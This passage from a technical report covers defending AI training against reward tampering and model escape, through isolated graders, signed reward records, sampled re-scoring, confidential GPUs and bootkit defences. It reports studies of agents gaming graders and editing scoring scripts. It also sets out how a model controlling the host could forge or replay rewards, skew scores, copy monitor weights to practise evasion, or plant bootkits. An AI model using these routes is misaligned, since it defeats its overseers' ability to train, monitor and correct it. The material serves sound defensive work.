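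*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering into reward function tampering and input tampering. In its example, an agent earns a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for each rock. The agent would tamper with the reward function if it altered the program that counts the points, and with the input if it gave that program false information about what is in the area.

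A TEE can prevent the host from altering the reward function, but it can't check that the inputs are true or stop a model from gaming the reward function. A grader in a confidential VM would run the flawed invoice tests exactly as written and report a pass. The company needs better tests, and better training data for the reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* considers gaming solvable in principle by improving the reward model, but leaves open whether this works in practice.

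Everitt and colleagues looked for ways to design an agent so that tampering with its reward would not help it reach its goal. This would protect the reward however capable the agent became. Isolation, which they did not propose, removes opportunities to tamper but leaves the incentive, so a more capable model may find an opportunity that the company missed.

Current models give the company reason to prepare for both problems. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, because the test may then not measure what the evaluator thinks it measures. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, found agents using leaked solutions and gaming graders in its own tests, and human reviewers confirmed the cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models that AISI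 examined tried to get around the rules of cybersecurity tests.

### What ordinary separation achieves

If the model controls only its sandbox, the company can prevent much of the tampering without special hardware. For example, it can simply keep the tests out of the sandbox until the model has finished. The training system in *Train What You Deploy* (2026) does this for a coding agent whose reward depends entirely on whether its tests pass. Its developers also tried all 14,601 tasks before training and found that 6.9% of one collection were invalid. A good program can get a zero on a faulty task, which distorts training even without an attacker.

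Some graders still run in the agent's own container, a lightweight sandbox that shares the host's kernel. Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, grade software engineering work this way, partly so the grader can inspect and run what the agent built. They copy in the marking criteria only after the agent has finished, stop any programs it left running, and check the hash of the grader's program. They also take the grade directly from the grader's output, because the agent could have prepared a false results file. These precautions depend on the kernel, so an agent that controlled it could defeat them.

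In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured the effect of scoring agents with code they could not edit. The agents tried to improve small machine-learning programs on three tasks, such as predicting credit risk. They could edit the scoring script, which was in the same folder as the programs. With evaluator locking, the test system ignored that script and calculated the score with a clean copy from outside the folder.

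The agents tampered with the scoring in about half of the episodes without being told to. Locking reduced the share of episodes that ended with a compromised score from half to zero. With locking, the median run took 25% to 31% longer, partly because the agents triggered more evaluations. For a control agent that edited nothing, locking the script and blocking access to the test data added only about 2% to the run time.

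Even with the evaluation script locked, a scripted attack reached the secret test data in every episode until Atinafu and Cohen also blocked access to the files. Their agents used small language models, and the study counted any edit to the script as an attempt to cheat, so the 50% attempt rate is weak evidence of how often a frontier model would try. The study did not cover escapes through the operating system.

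### BenchShield's seven dimensions

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 456 runs selected from more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks. Three annotators reviewed each run and found reward hacking, in which an agent obtains a false score, in 314 of them (69%). They divided it into 419 episodes across 178 task packages, each containing the files and settings for a task. The selection includes exploits that researchers had deliberately elicited, so 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

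Zheng and colleagues defined seven dimensions of reward integrity. They then checked, for every episode, which of six common isolation measures would have made it impossible. The most effective measure was running the grader in a separate environment that receives only the files the task tells the agent to submit.

| Dimension | Requirement | Effect of a separate grader environment |
|---|---|---|
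| I1, observation | The agent cannot see protected material, such as hidden tests | Removes 82–95% of exposed packages |
| I2, authority | The agent cannot change anything that belongs to the grader | Removes 82–95% of exposed packages |
| I3, handoff | Only declared files pass from the agent to the grader | Removes 82–95% of exposed packages |
| I4, reward provenance | The recorded score comes from the grader's own output | Removes 82–95% of exposed packages |
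| I5, failure handling | A crash, timeout or unreadable result never counts as a pass | None |
| I6, release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files do not reveal secrets or affect later runs | Some |
| I7, semantic adequacy | A pass means that the agent did the intended task | None |

The range covers the results for the first four dimensions. A package counts as removed on a dimension only if the measure would have blocked every recorded episode involving that package. Hiding the grader's files until grading alone produced most of the improvement in I1. Running the agent as an ordinary user removed about half of the exposed packages on I1 and I2. Blocking network access removed only 2%, because most of the exploits were local.

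Isolation has no effect on I5 and I7 because they depend on how the grader interprets a result. The company can fix I5 with ordinary programming, by making every grader failure either count as a fail or stop the run. I7 is harder to fix. In one task, an agent that worked out its answers and another that copied them from leaked labels both received full marks, because the grader checked only the finished answers, which don't show how an agent obtained them.

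The study estimates what isolation would have prevented in recorded runs, but an agent blocked on one route can try another. Zheng and colleagues also trust the host, the operating system and the software that runs the containers, so their results apply to a model confined to its sandbox.

### Repairing the grader as well as moving it

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automatically moved each grader into its own sandbox, then tested what determined attackers could still do. One AI model looked for ways to pass without doing the task, and a repair model patched the grader or restricted which files could reach it. Before accepting a patch, the system reviewed it, replayed known good solutions and had a fresh agent solve the task honestly. It then attacked the repaired version again.

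The models doing this work were weaker than the ones used for the final test. These are the success rates per attempt for one of the stronger models, Claude Opus 5, on 102 Terminal Bench tasks:

| State of the grader | Honest solutions | Attacks without help | Attacks with the grader's source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

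Separation alone cut the success of unaided attacks by more than half but hardly affected attackers who knew the source code. After the repairs, knowing the code still raised the success rate from 12.1% to 63.1%. The training company should therefore keep both its grader's code and its tests secret, and continue repairing the code in case it leaks.

The company also needs to check that the separation works. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, put a canary, a secret string with no other use, on the evaluator's network. Before every run, the host fetched the string to confirm that the evaluator's server was working. The run then started only if the agent could not fetch the string, even with the server's exact address, and could not read the evaluator's data through its own files. In every cycle, the system also searched the agent's output for the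 string and never found it.

Such a test catches mistakes in the network settings only on the routes it tries. The training company could also put canaries in its hidden tests and search submitted programs for them. That would detect a copied test file but not a program that contained only the answers. Park and Choi's study was a small pilot, and its checks depended on a trustworthy host.

### What a TEE adds when the host is hostile

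If the model has taken over the host, separate sandboxes no longer protect the grader. The company can move the grader into a confidential VM, as it did with the monitor, and have the key server send it the tests, the answer key and a signing key once the VM passes attestation. The host then cannot read the tests or forge the signature on a score.

Researchers have already applied this idea to evaluations. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed that the owner of a model and the owner of a secret benchmark each encrypt their files for a TEE, which would run the test without showing either party the other's files. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) built a working prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The prototype runs the test in a sandbox within the TEE, then publishes a signed result in a public log with hashes of the model, test code and data. Outsiders can inspect the TEE's basic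 software and compare hashes to confirm that two models took the same secret test, but they have to trust someone who has read the test to judge its quality.

The prototype could not use a graphics processor. Running a language model with eight billion parameters in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor outside the enclave. The extra cost matters for the company's reward model, which is also a language model, but much less for a grader that only runs programs and compares their answers.

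The company also has to decide where to run the submitted program. If it runs in the original sandbox, the host can read the test inputs and change the answers. Running it in the grader's confidential VM prevents this but puts hostile code in the same VM as the answer key. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, some graders opened submitted files in a way that let those files run code during grading. It is safer to keep the program separate from the answer key by running it in a second confidential VM with no network access. This VM runs one program, sends the answers to the grader over an encrypted connection, and is then deleted along with anything the program left behind.

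### A signed reward record

A signature on the number alone would not be enough, because the host could attach a signed "1" to any program. The grader should instead sign a record that ties the score to what it tested. The invoice program's record might look like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Task | invoice-sort | Prevents use of the score for another task |
| Output hash | 9f3c… | Identifies the exact program |
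| Grader measurement | 71b0… | Identifies the code that gave the score |
| Reward | 0 | Gives the grader's result |
| Counter | 5,032 | Gives the record's place in the grader's sequence |

The reward model would sign a similar record for the clarity score. A checker on another machine, such as the key server, compares each record with the program the model wrote. If the host uses another program's pass, the output hash does not match.

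A replayed reward is harder to notice. Suppose the same invoice program passed last week because the hidden tests covered only one year, and the grader signed record 4,110 with a reward of 1. The company then noticed the mistake, and the key server sent the running grader better tests. When the model submits the program again, the grader signs record 5,032 with a reward of 0. The host discards that record and presents the old one.

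The old record has a genuine signature and the right task and output hash. Its measurement is also right, because the tests arrived after launch and the grader's measured code has not changed. Only the counter reveals the replay, because the checker has already accepted record 5,031 and the next must be 5,032. The counter also reveals missing records. Without it, the host could discard failures unnoticed and let the model train only on its successes.

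A nonce from the checker could also stop the replay, as it does for attestation reports, but it would not reveal whether the host had dropped records for requests unknown to the checker. Schnabl and colleagues omit replay protection from their protocols but say that a real system would need it.

Restarting the grader resets its counter, and two copies of the grader could produce the same numbers. The key server should therefore give each copy a new signing key whenever it starts, and the checker should keep a separate count for each key. Records signed with an old key are then no longer valid for new rewards.

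The record does not guarantee that training uses the reward. The training software still runs on the host, so a model that controls the host can make the software update the weights as if the signed 0 were a 1. The software can then send the checker the authentic record with a false report that it used the 0.

### Re-scoring a sample

Re-scoring gives the company a check that does not depend on the original grader. An isolated machine scores the model's submitted programs again and compares the results with the rewards the training software reports. This can reveal forged scores when the grader runs as an ordinary program. It also helps if an attacker has broken into an attested grader after launch, because that grader could sign false scores with a valid key.

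Scoring everything twice would be expensive, so the isolated machine can check a random sample. Suppose the training software reports 1,000 rewards, an attacker has forged 20 of them, and the machine checks 100. The first forged reward escapes if it is among the 900 that the machine does not check. The next escapes if it is among the remaining 899 out of 999, and so on. The chance that all 20 escape is

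(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (881/981) ≈ 0.12.

If an attacker forges 20 rewards in a batch of 1,000, a random check of 100 misses all of them about 12% of the time. Checking 200 lowers that to about 1%. If the attacker forges only one reward, a check of 100 misses it 90% of the time. If the attacker spreads the 20 forgeries evenly over ten batches and 100 rewards are checked in each, the chance of escaping every check is still about 12%. Spreading them does delay discovery, and the model trains on forged rewards in the meantime.

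The isolated machine must choose its sample only after the training software has committed to all 1,000 rewards, because an attacker who knew the sample in advance would forge only the rewards outside it. The machine also needs the exact text the model wrote, which it can check against the output hash. If it finds a forgery, the company should discard the batch and go back to weights saved before that batch. The company could instead wait for the check before each update, which would slow training but keep detected forgeries out of the weights.

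Scores from a reward model are harder to check than passes and fails. The same reward model can give slightly different scores on different processors, so the isolated machine must accept small differences. If it allows a difference of 0.01, an attacker could raise the score of every program with long comments by 0.009 and never fail a check. The company should also check the average difference for each kind of program, because this attack would push scores in one direction, while harmless rounding errors should usually go in both.

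Re-scoring does not catch gaming, because the isolated machine would give a program that exploits a weak test the same undeserved pass.

### Checking the weight update

Even if the grader produces correct scores, the training software could report those scores and train on different ones. To detect this, the company has to check the weight updates.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update in a signed log that the training software can only add to. Each entry contains short fingerprints of the training data and of the weights before and after the update. The system then repeats randomly chosen updates and checks that they produce the recorded result. For a two-billion-parameter language model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The training company would have to include the signed rewards in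 the recorded data. Repeating an update with the correct rewards would then reveal whether a false reward had been used.

The fast version relies on an obfuscated program that signs the log on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy or imitate this program. That assumption is risky if a model with advanced hacking skills controls the host, so the company would do better to run the program in a TEE.

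Another approach takes the weight update away from the untrusted software. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) keep the weights in a TEE on the main processor and make every update there. Ordinary graphics processors do the heaviest computation, calculating how the weights should change, and the TEE checks randomly chosen steps by recalculating them. This made training 4.4% to 14.9% slower on language-model tasks, whereas training entirely in the TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

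Ge and colleagues designed their system to prove that a company had added the random noise needed to protect people's data, but the training company could adapt it to rewards. The trusted execution environment (TEE) would accept only signed reward records and use them when it recalculated a training step. As with re-scoring, small numerical differences would be a problem, because the TEE's processor and the one used for training do not produce identical results. Ge and colleagues therefore track the differences that the TEE has tolerated on the steps it checks and limit their total.

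Their evidence on rare tampering is less useful for the training server. In their experiments, an attacker who falsified fewer than 50 steps gained little or no accuracy. But that attacker wanted a more accurate model, and the privacy method limited how much each training example could change the weights. A model trying to preserve one behaviour might need fewer false steps, especially without that limit. The company would therefore have to run its own attacks before deciding how many steps to check.

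## Running a monitor or reward model on a GPU

Unlike the grader, the company's monitor and reward model are language models, which normally run on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A GPU has its own cores and memory, and Gloria Z notes that the main processor's memory controller does not manage that memory. A confidential VM's protection therefore does not extend to the GPU.

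A monitor might be a language model with eight billion parameters whose software runs in a confidential VM while an ordinary GPU does the arithmetic. The VM has to send the GPU the model's weights and each command, and the GPU sends back the result. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that an untrusted hypervisor can see these transfers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) adds that the host's administrators can normally read and change the GPU's memory directly. Even if the VM passed attestation, a monitored model that controlled the host could copy the monitor's weights and use them to practise evading the monitor, or overwrite a score before the VM read it.

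### How the GPU joins the confidential VM

Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which arrived with the H100 and its Hopper generation, extends the protected area to the GPU. It needs a confidential VM on the main processor, for example under SEV-SNP or TDX. The setup has five steps:

1. The GPU checks its firmware. Security processors inside the GPU verify Nvidia's signature on each piece before running it.
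2. The GPU closes most of its memory to the host. A firewall also hides most of its control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's registers from the host, 0.02% of the fields returned a non-zero value in confidential mode, compared with 7.94% outside it. They want Nvidia to explain what the remaining 1,042 fields do.
3. The driver in the VM and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared secret. From it they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic.
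4. The GPU signs an attestation report. Nvidia burned a unique identity key into the chip at manufacture, and a chain of certificates links the report's signature to that key and to Nvidia. A verifier in the VM checks the chain, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any certificate, and compares the firmware measurements with Nvidia's reference values.
5. If the checks succeed, the VM allows programs to use the GPU.

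The GPU still can't read the VM's private memory, so the two exchange data through staging buffers, which are areas of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The driver encrypts a command in private memory and puts the encrypted copy in a buffer. The GPU fetches it, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. The monitor's result returns the same way.

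Each end also counts the messages. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that an old message fails the check because the receiver's count has since increased. So even against someone with equipment on the wires, this connection has the freshness that TDX and SEV-SNP lack for main memory.

Gu and colleagues found gaps in this protection. On their H100, the driver encrypted its control commands, but the host could still read and change the queue's bookkeeping data. This let the host track activity and might let it reorder, repeat or drop commands. The timing of some transfers also revealed their size. The team could not fully check the software that moves weights and user data, because Nvidia does not publish its source code. They reported the findings to Nvidia.

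### Checking both processors before releasing the keys

The company's key server has to check both the VM and the GPU. If it checked only the VM, the host could attach a GPU with confidential mode switched off, and a carelessly written monitor would send its weights to that GPU.

Nvidia offers a service that checks the GPU's report together with the main processor's measurements. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says this check runs once, at startup, so it adds no overhead to each monitor call. Gloria Z describes a different arrangement at the company Tinfoil, where the first program that the VM starts checks the GPU. The VM's launch measurement covers that program, and the program adds its result to the main processor's signed report. A key server could then verify both devices from one report before releasing the monitor's weights and signing key.

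The check should also reject a GPU in Nvidia's developer mode, which encrypts the same traffic but turns on performance counters that can reveal what a program is doing. The VM has to repeat the check after every GPU reset, because a reset destroys the session keys.

Combined attestation does not make the two devices independent safeguards. The company relies on both Nvidia and the processor's maker, and an attacker who steals attestation keys from a main processor can make a false GPU setup look genuine.

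### From Hopper to Rubin

The H100's original confidential mode supports only one GPU. For models that need more memory, Nvidia later added a mode that gives all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential VM. Nvidia extended attestation to the switches between the GPUs but, for speed, left traffic unencrypted on NVLink, its direct connection between GPUs. The H100 also keeps data unencrypted in its memory. Reading that data would require probing inside the chip package, an attack Nvidia excludes from its threat model.

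Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink and allows up to eight GPUs in one confidential VM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory.

Blackwell was also meant to remove the staging buffers. A standard called TDISP lets a confidential VM accept a device as trusted, after which the device can read and write the VM's private memory directly, over an encrypted connection. This should be faster, but it makes the GPU part of the VM's TCB. A compromised GPU with direct access might reach the monitor's signing key, whereas with staging buffers it can reach only what the VM sends it.

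Support for TDISP has arrived slowly. Nertney and Mandakolathur listed it as an option for Blackwell in August 2025, if the processor, firmware and driver supported it. Gu and colleagues, citing the notes for a later driver, report that both generations still used only staging buffers. Linux gained initial support for the encrypted connection in February 2026, but in June TDISP was still unavailable on the Blackwell server tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

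Rubin extends the protection from one server to a rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale TEE and promises "near-unencrypted performance" in *Confidential AI Solutions*. These are Nvidia's claims, and the measurements below come from older chips.

### What confidential mode costs

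Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with confidential mode on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. The company's name suggests a commercial interest in good results, but they also published bad ones. The table gives the loss of throughput, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model produces per second.

| Model and hardware | Requests at once | Throughput lost |
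|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one B200, standard software | 16 | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, one B200, standard software | 64 | 38.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, one B200 | 64 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one B200, patched software | 1 to 32 | At most 0.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s, 2,048-token answers | 32 | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s, 256-token answers | 32 | 14.4% |

Most of the large loss on Qwen3-8B comes from the GPU waiting, rather than from encryption itself. A language model writes one token at a time, and the main processor normally copies each token from the GPU while the GPU works on the next. In confidential mode, this copy makes the GPU wait. The patched software moves the copy to a background worker. Confidential mode also raises the time to start a piece of work on the GPU from 3.5 to about 16 microseconds, so software that starts hundreds of small pieces per token slows down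 much more than software that bundles them. Nemotron loses little because it cannot overlap copying one token with working on the next, even with confidential mode off.

With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them slows the model in a way that patches can't fix. The slowdown is greatest while the model reads its input, so the overall slowdown is smaller when the answer is long. A large monitor may read pages of logs and then write only a short verdict, so the company should plan for a slowdown closer to 14% than 3%.

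The company can reduce the performance loss by changing how it divides the model among GPUs. With 32,000-token inputs and 256-token answers, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.5% of its performance on four GPUs when pairs of them shared the work of each attention layer, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Qwen3.5-397B lost only 1.9% on eight GPUs that each handled attention alone. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the loss also grew with input length in the first arrangement and shrank in the second.

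Other tests are broadly consistent with the tuned results. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured a loss of 4% to 8% on the H100. Nvidia reports losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for Qwen3.5-397B on its newer B300, with between 4 and 256 requests at once. The "98%" of normal performance in Nvidia's headline is a 2% loss, near the low end of that range.

The company could also use confidential mode to protect the training software, which could otherwise ignore a signed reward. Asad and Grunseid found that the mode made training on eight B200s take 11% to 13% longer in the recommended number format. Ge and colleagues measured a far larger slowdown, eight- to ninefold, for training entirely inside a TEE on the main processor. But frontier training runs span many servers, and confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between a GPU and the network card. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much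 that would slow a larger run.

### The delay for one command

Suppose the company's monitor runs as fast as Qwen3-8B on one B200, 64 sandboxes submit commands at once, and the monitor writes 200 tokens of reasoning before each verdict. With standard software, the first token takes 259 milliseconds with confidential mode off and 409 with it on. Each later token takes 5.48 milliseconds with it off and 8.28 with it on.

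- Off: 259 + 199 × 5.48 ≈ 1,350 milliseconds
- On: 409 + 199 × 8.28 ≈ 2,057 milliseconds

Confidential mode adds about 0.7 seconds to each command, or 35 seconds to a 50-command task. If patched software cuts the difference to 1%, the delay falls to about 0.01 seconds per command and less than a second per task. The company should check its software version before deciding that GPU protection is too slow.

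A monitor that wrote only "allow" or "block" would generate a single token, so confidential mode would add 0.15 seconds even with standard software. But the company would lose the written reasoning, which may improve the verdict and helps people review it.

### A small classifier on the main processor

The company could avoid the GPU by using a much smaller monitor, such as a classifier that outputs only a suspicion score. It could run entirely inside a TEE on the main processor, or on a DPU, a network card with its own processors. The TCB would then exclude the GPU's firmware, Nvidia's driver and Nvidia's certificates, and the host would have no staging buffers to observe.

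*Confidential LLM Inference* found that processor TEEs reduce throughput by less than 10% and increase latency by less than 20%, and that they can be cheaper or more secure than GPU TEEs. Those percentages compare a processor with and without its TEE, so they exclude the added cost of using a processor instead of a GPU, which can be much larger. The language model that Schnabl and colleagues ran in an enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as on a GPU. The classifier is therefore cheap because it is small, and a company that moved its full monitor to the main processor would probably pay far more.

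The small classifier is likely to miss attacks that a larger monitor would catch. It may recognise a command that deletes logs but miss an upload spread over ten harmless-looking commands. None of these papers measures how many more attacks a smaller monitor misses, so the company would have to test both monitors on the same known attacks, with both set to the same rate of false alarms.

Using the classifier as a filter for the large monitor saves GPU time, but the large monitor never checks the harmful commands that the classifier misses. Suppose the large monitor would catch 95% of harmful commands, but the classifier passes it only 90% of them. If the large monitor also catches 95% of those, the pair catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. The classifier therefore has to send the large monitor nearly every harmful command, even if it also sends many harmless ones. It is safer to let simple written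 rules approve a short list of harmless commands and send the rest to the large monitor.

### Sharing a GPU with the watched model

An eight-billion-parameter monitor uses about 16 of a B200's 183 gigabytes of memory, so the company may want to run the watched model on the same GPU. In the modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, each GPU is assigned to one confidential VM at a time, so the monitor and the watched model could share a GPU only by running in the same VM. If the watched model then took over that VM's kernel, it would control the GPU's driver and could reach the monitor's data.

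Outside confidential mode, Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can divide a GPU into partitions, each with its own share of cores and memory. This keeps ordinary programs apart, but it doesn't protect them from the host. Gu and colleagues also cite earlier research that found weaknesses in MIG's isolation by studying the GPU's address-translation caches. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) notes that Nvidia had presented sharing one H100 among several customers as a use for confidential computing, and warns that older GPU vulnerabilities might apply there.

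These attacks require the attacker to run their own code on the GPU. A watched model that only produces text cannot do that, but one that trains small models in its sandbox or controls the host can. The company should give the monitor its own GPU, attached to the monitor's confidential VM. That GPU can still be in the same server as the others because, according to ACM Queue, a second firewall blocks other GPUs on NVLink from the protected memory.

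To use the spare capacity, the company could put the reward model on the monitor's GPU, in the same VM. The company owns both, but each reads text that the watched model wrote, so a bug in either could expose the other. The monitor's signing key would be safer in a separate small VM that receives only finished verdicts, although an attacker who took over the monitor could still send that VM false verdicts.

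## Firmware and bootkit attacks

Suppose the company discovers that the model has taken over the host. It disconnects the server, erases the disks and installs a clean operating system. But the model may already have planted a bootkit, which is malware that takes control during startup, before the operating system and its defences load. The new system would then be compromised as soon as it started.

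### How a server starts

Each stage of startup loads the next, so an attacker who controls one stage can alter everything that follows. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, describe the order on an AMD server:

1. The security processor starts before any of the main cores. It runs firmware that AMD has signed, sets up the memory and wakes one main core.
2. That core runs the platform firmware (UEFI), which comes from a flash chip on the motherboard. AMD writes part of this firmware and the motherboard's maker writes the rest. It starts the other cores and configures devices such as disks and network cards.
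3. The platform firmware starts the bootloader, a small program that normally sits on its own partition of the disk.
4. The bootloader loads the hypervisor and the host's operating system.
5. The host asks the security processor to turn on SEV-SNP. Only then can the monitor's confidential VM start.

A bootkit enters at the second or third step. Its location determines how hard it is to remove.

| Location of the bootkit | After reinstalling the operating system | After replacing the disk | After rewriting the flash chip |
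|---|---|---|---|
| Boot partition on the disk | May survive | Gone | Survives |
| Flash chip on the motherboard | Survives | Survives | Gone, if the bootkit cannot interfere with the rewriting |

The monitor's confidential VM also has its own virtual UEFI, which starts the guest operating system. The launch measurement covers this virtual firmware, so an altered copy would change the hash that the key server checks.

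### Secure Boot and measured boot

Secure Boot stops the platform firmware from running startup software that lacks an approved signature. The firmware stores a list of trusted certificates and a revocation list of programs it must reject even if their signatures are valid. If the model replaced the server's bootloader with its own program, the firmware would find no valid signature and refuse to start it. But the platform firmware performs this check, so a bootkit in the flash chip can skip it.

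Measured boot blocks nothing and instead records what ran. Before each component starts, the previous one hashes it and adds the hash to a register in the TPM, the security chip that many servers carry:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Software cannot set this register to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears it. A malicious bootloader therefore can't erase the record of its own hash. The company's key server can request a signed copy of the register from the TPM and compare it with the expected value. The malicious bootloader runs normally until someone makes that comparison.

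Measured boot is weak at the start of the chain because the first piece of platform firmware measures itself. A bootkit there could record the hash of the original firmware instead of its own. Intel's Boot Guard and AMD's Platform Secure Boot address this by having the processor verify that firmware before running it, using a public key whose hash the server's maker has burned into the chip. Some server makers don't enable these features.

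### Bootkits in practice

In 2018, the security company ESET described LoJax, the first UEFI rootkit found in a real attack. The attackers were a Russian-linked espionage group often called Fancy Bear. They already had administrator rights on the victim's Windows computer and used them to write a malicious module into the flash chip that holds the firmware. This worked on machines whose makers had left the chip's write protection off or configured it badly. At each start, the module put the group's malware back on the disk, so reinstalling Windows or replacing the disk did not remove it. The attack did not require physical access, which makes it relevant to a model that has gained administrator rights on the host.

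BlackLotus, which ESET analysed in 2023, bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 computers. It installed an old Microsoft-signed boot program that contained a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022 but had not yet revoked the old version, so the firmware still accepted it. BlackLotus used the flaw to run its own code and then switched off several Windows defences. Its files were on the boot partition, so replacing the disk removed them, but not the key that BlackLotus had added to the firmware's settings.

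In September 2025, ESET reported HybridPetya, ransomware that installs a bootkit. One version exploited a signed recovery program that loaded an unsigned file without checking it. Microsoft had revoked that program in a January 2025 update, so the attack worked only on machines without that update. ESET had no evidence that anyone had used HybridPetya against real victims.

All three targeted Windows, while training servers usually run Linux. The first known UEFI bootkit for Linux, Bootkitty, appeared in 2024 and was a student project that Secure Boot would normally block. But most Linux systems start through a small program signed by Microsoft, and a server that accepts Microsoft's signatures will usually accept any vulnerable program that Microsoft has signed and not revoked.

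### Revocation and the certificates that expire in 2026

Revocation lags behind patching because it can stop working machines from starting. If Microsoft revokes an old boot program, installation disks and backups that contain it also stop working. After BlackLotus, Microsoft released a further fix in May 2023 but left the revocation off by default and introduced it in stages.

The company also has to replace the Secure Boot certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. The certificate that authorises changes to the firmware's lists of trusted and revoked software expired in June 2026, as did the one used to verify Linux's first boot program. The certificate for the Windows bootloader expires in October 2026. Existing machines will still start, because firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks boot software. But a machine without the 2023 replacements cannot accept revocations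 signed with the new key, so it will keep trusting signed boot programs that are later found to be vulnerable.

Installing the new certificates also changes the measured-boot record, because the record includes the certificate lists. The company should calculate the new expected value first, or the key server will treat the update as an attack.

### What changes with a confidential VM

A bootkit that controls startup can defeat a monitor such as Kairos, which only an ordinary hypervisor protects, by loading an altered hypervisor or leaving the monitor out.

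A confidential VM is meant to withstand this attacker. AMD's threat model treats the hardware, the microcode, the security processor's firmware and the VM's image as trusted, but not the platform firmware. Intel's TDX has a similar boundary. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026), a review for Google, lists the BIOS (the platform firmware) and system management mode (SMM) among the attackers that TDX should resist. SMM is a processor mode that the firmware sets up for itself and that the operating system cannot inspect.

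Even if the isolation works perfectly, a bootkit can still do whatever a hostile host administrator can, such as denying the monitor processor time or sending it false commands. The separate gateway limits both attacks.

A bootkit can also try to exploit configuration mistakes. It could turn SEV-SNP off and start the monitor as an ordinary virtual machine, which might work if the key server doesn't require an attestation report. It could describe fake devices to a guest that trusts such descriptions, a flaw that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system. It may also be able to bring back old flaws, because the flash chip that holds the platform firmware also holds the security processor's firmware. AMD's signature prevents a bootkit from altering the security processor's firmware, but an older version with a known flaw is also validly signed.

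### Fabricked

In April 2026, Schlüter and colleagues published Fabricked, an attack by the platform firmware, which a confidential VM is supposed to distrust. It exploited Infinity Fabric, the network inside AMD's processors that directs each memory request to ordinary memory or to a device. The security processor sets the routes to memory, and the firmware sets the routes to devices because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are present. The firmware should then have the security processor lock the settings.

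The researchers found two faults. The security processor never checked that the device routes were locked before it turned on SEV-SNP, and the network applied those routes first when the security processor itself wrote to memory. Malicious firmware could leave the routes unlocked, and a malicious hypervisor could then divert the entries that the security processor writes into the reverse map table, which records the owner of each memory page. The security processor reported success even though the entries never arrived, and the hypervisor could then rewrite the table that was supposed to restrict it.

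Schlüter and colleagues used this control in two ways. AMD offers a debug mode in which the hypervisor can have a VM's memory decrypted. The attestation report shows whether this mode is on, so the company's key server would reject a monitor that started in it. They turned it on after the VM had passed attestation. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and they could retry without the VM detecting it. Over 1,006 experiments, they needed an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. They also replaced an altered VM's launch measurement with a genuine VM's, which worked every time.

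On the training server, debug mode would expose the monitor's threshold and signing key. A forged measurement would be worse, because the model could start a monitor that approves everything and the key server would send that monitor the secrets.

The researchers tested only a Zen 5 processor, because they had no suitable motherboard for older generations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) says that the flaw affects "some Zen 5-based products", but lists patches for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which span Zen 3 to Zen 5. A company with any of these processors should install the patch. AMD rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10, but this score is a poor guide to how urgently the company should act, because AMD mentions only a loss of integrity and the researchers could also read the VM's memory.

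To use the Fabricked attack, a model that has escaped onto the host must first write malicious firmware to the flash chip, and that firmware takes effect only when the server restarts. Write protection could stop the model from changing the firmware, and an unexplained restart would alert the company.

### BREAKFAST

In *BREAKFAST*, published a month later, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde describe an attack that needs only control of the hypervisor, not malicious firmware. The attack turns the security processor into a confused deputy, a privileged component that an attacker tricks into misusing its powers.

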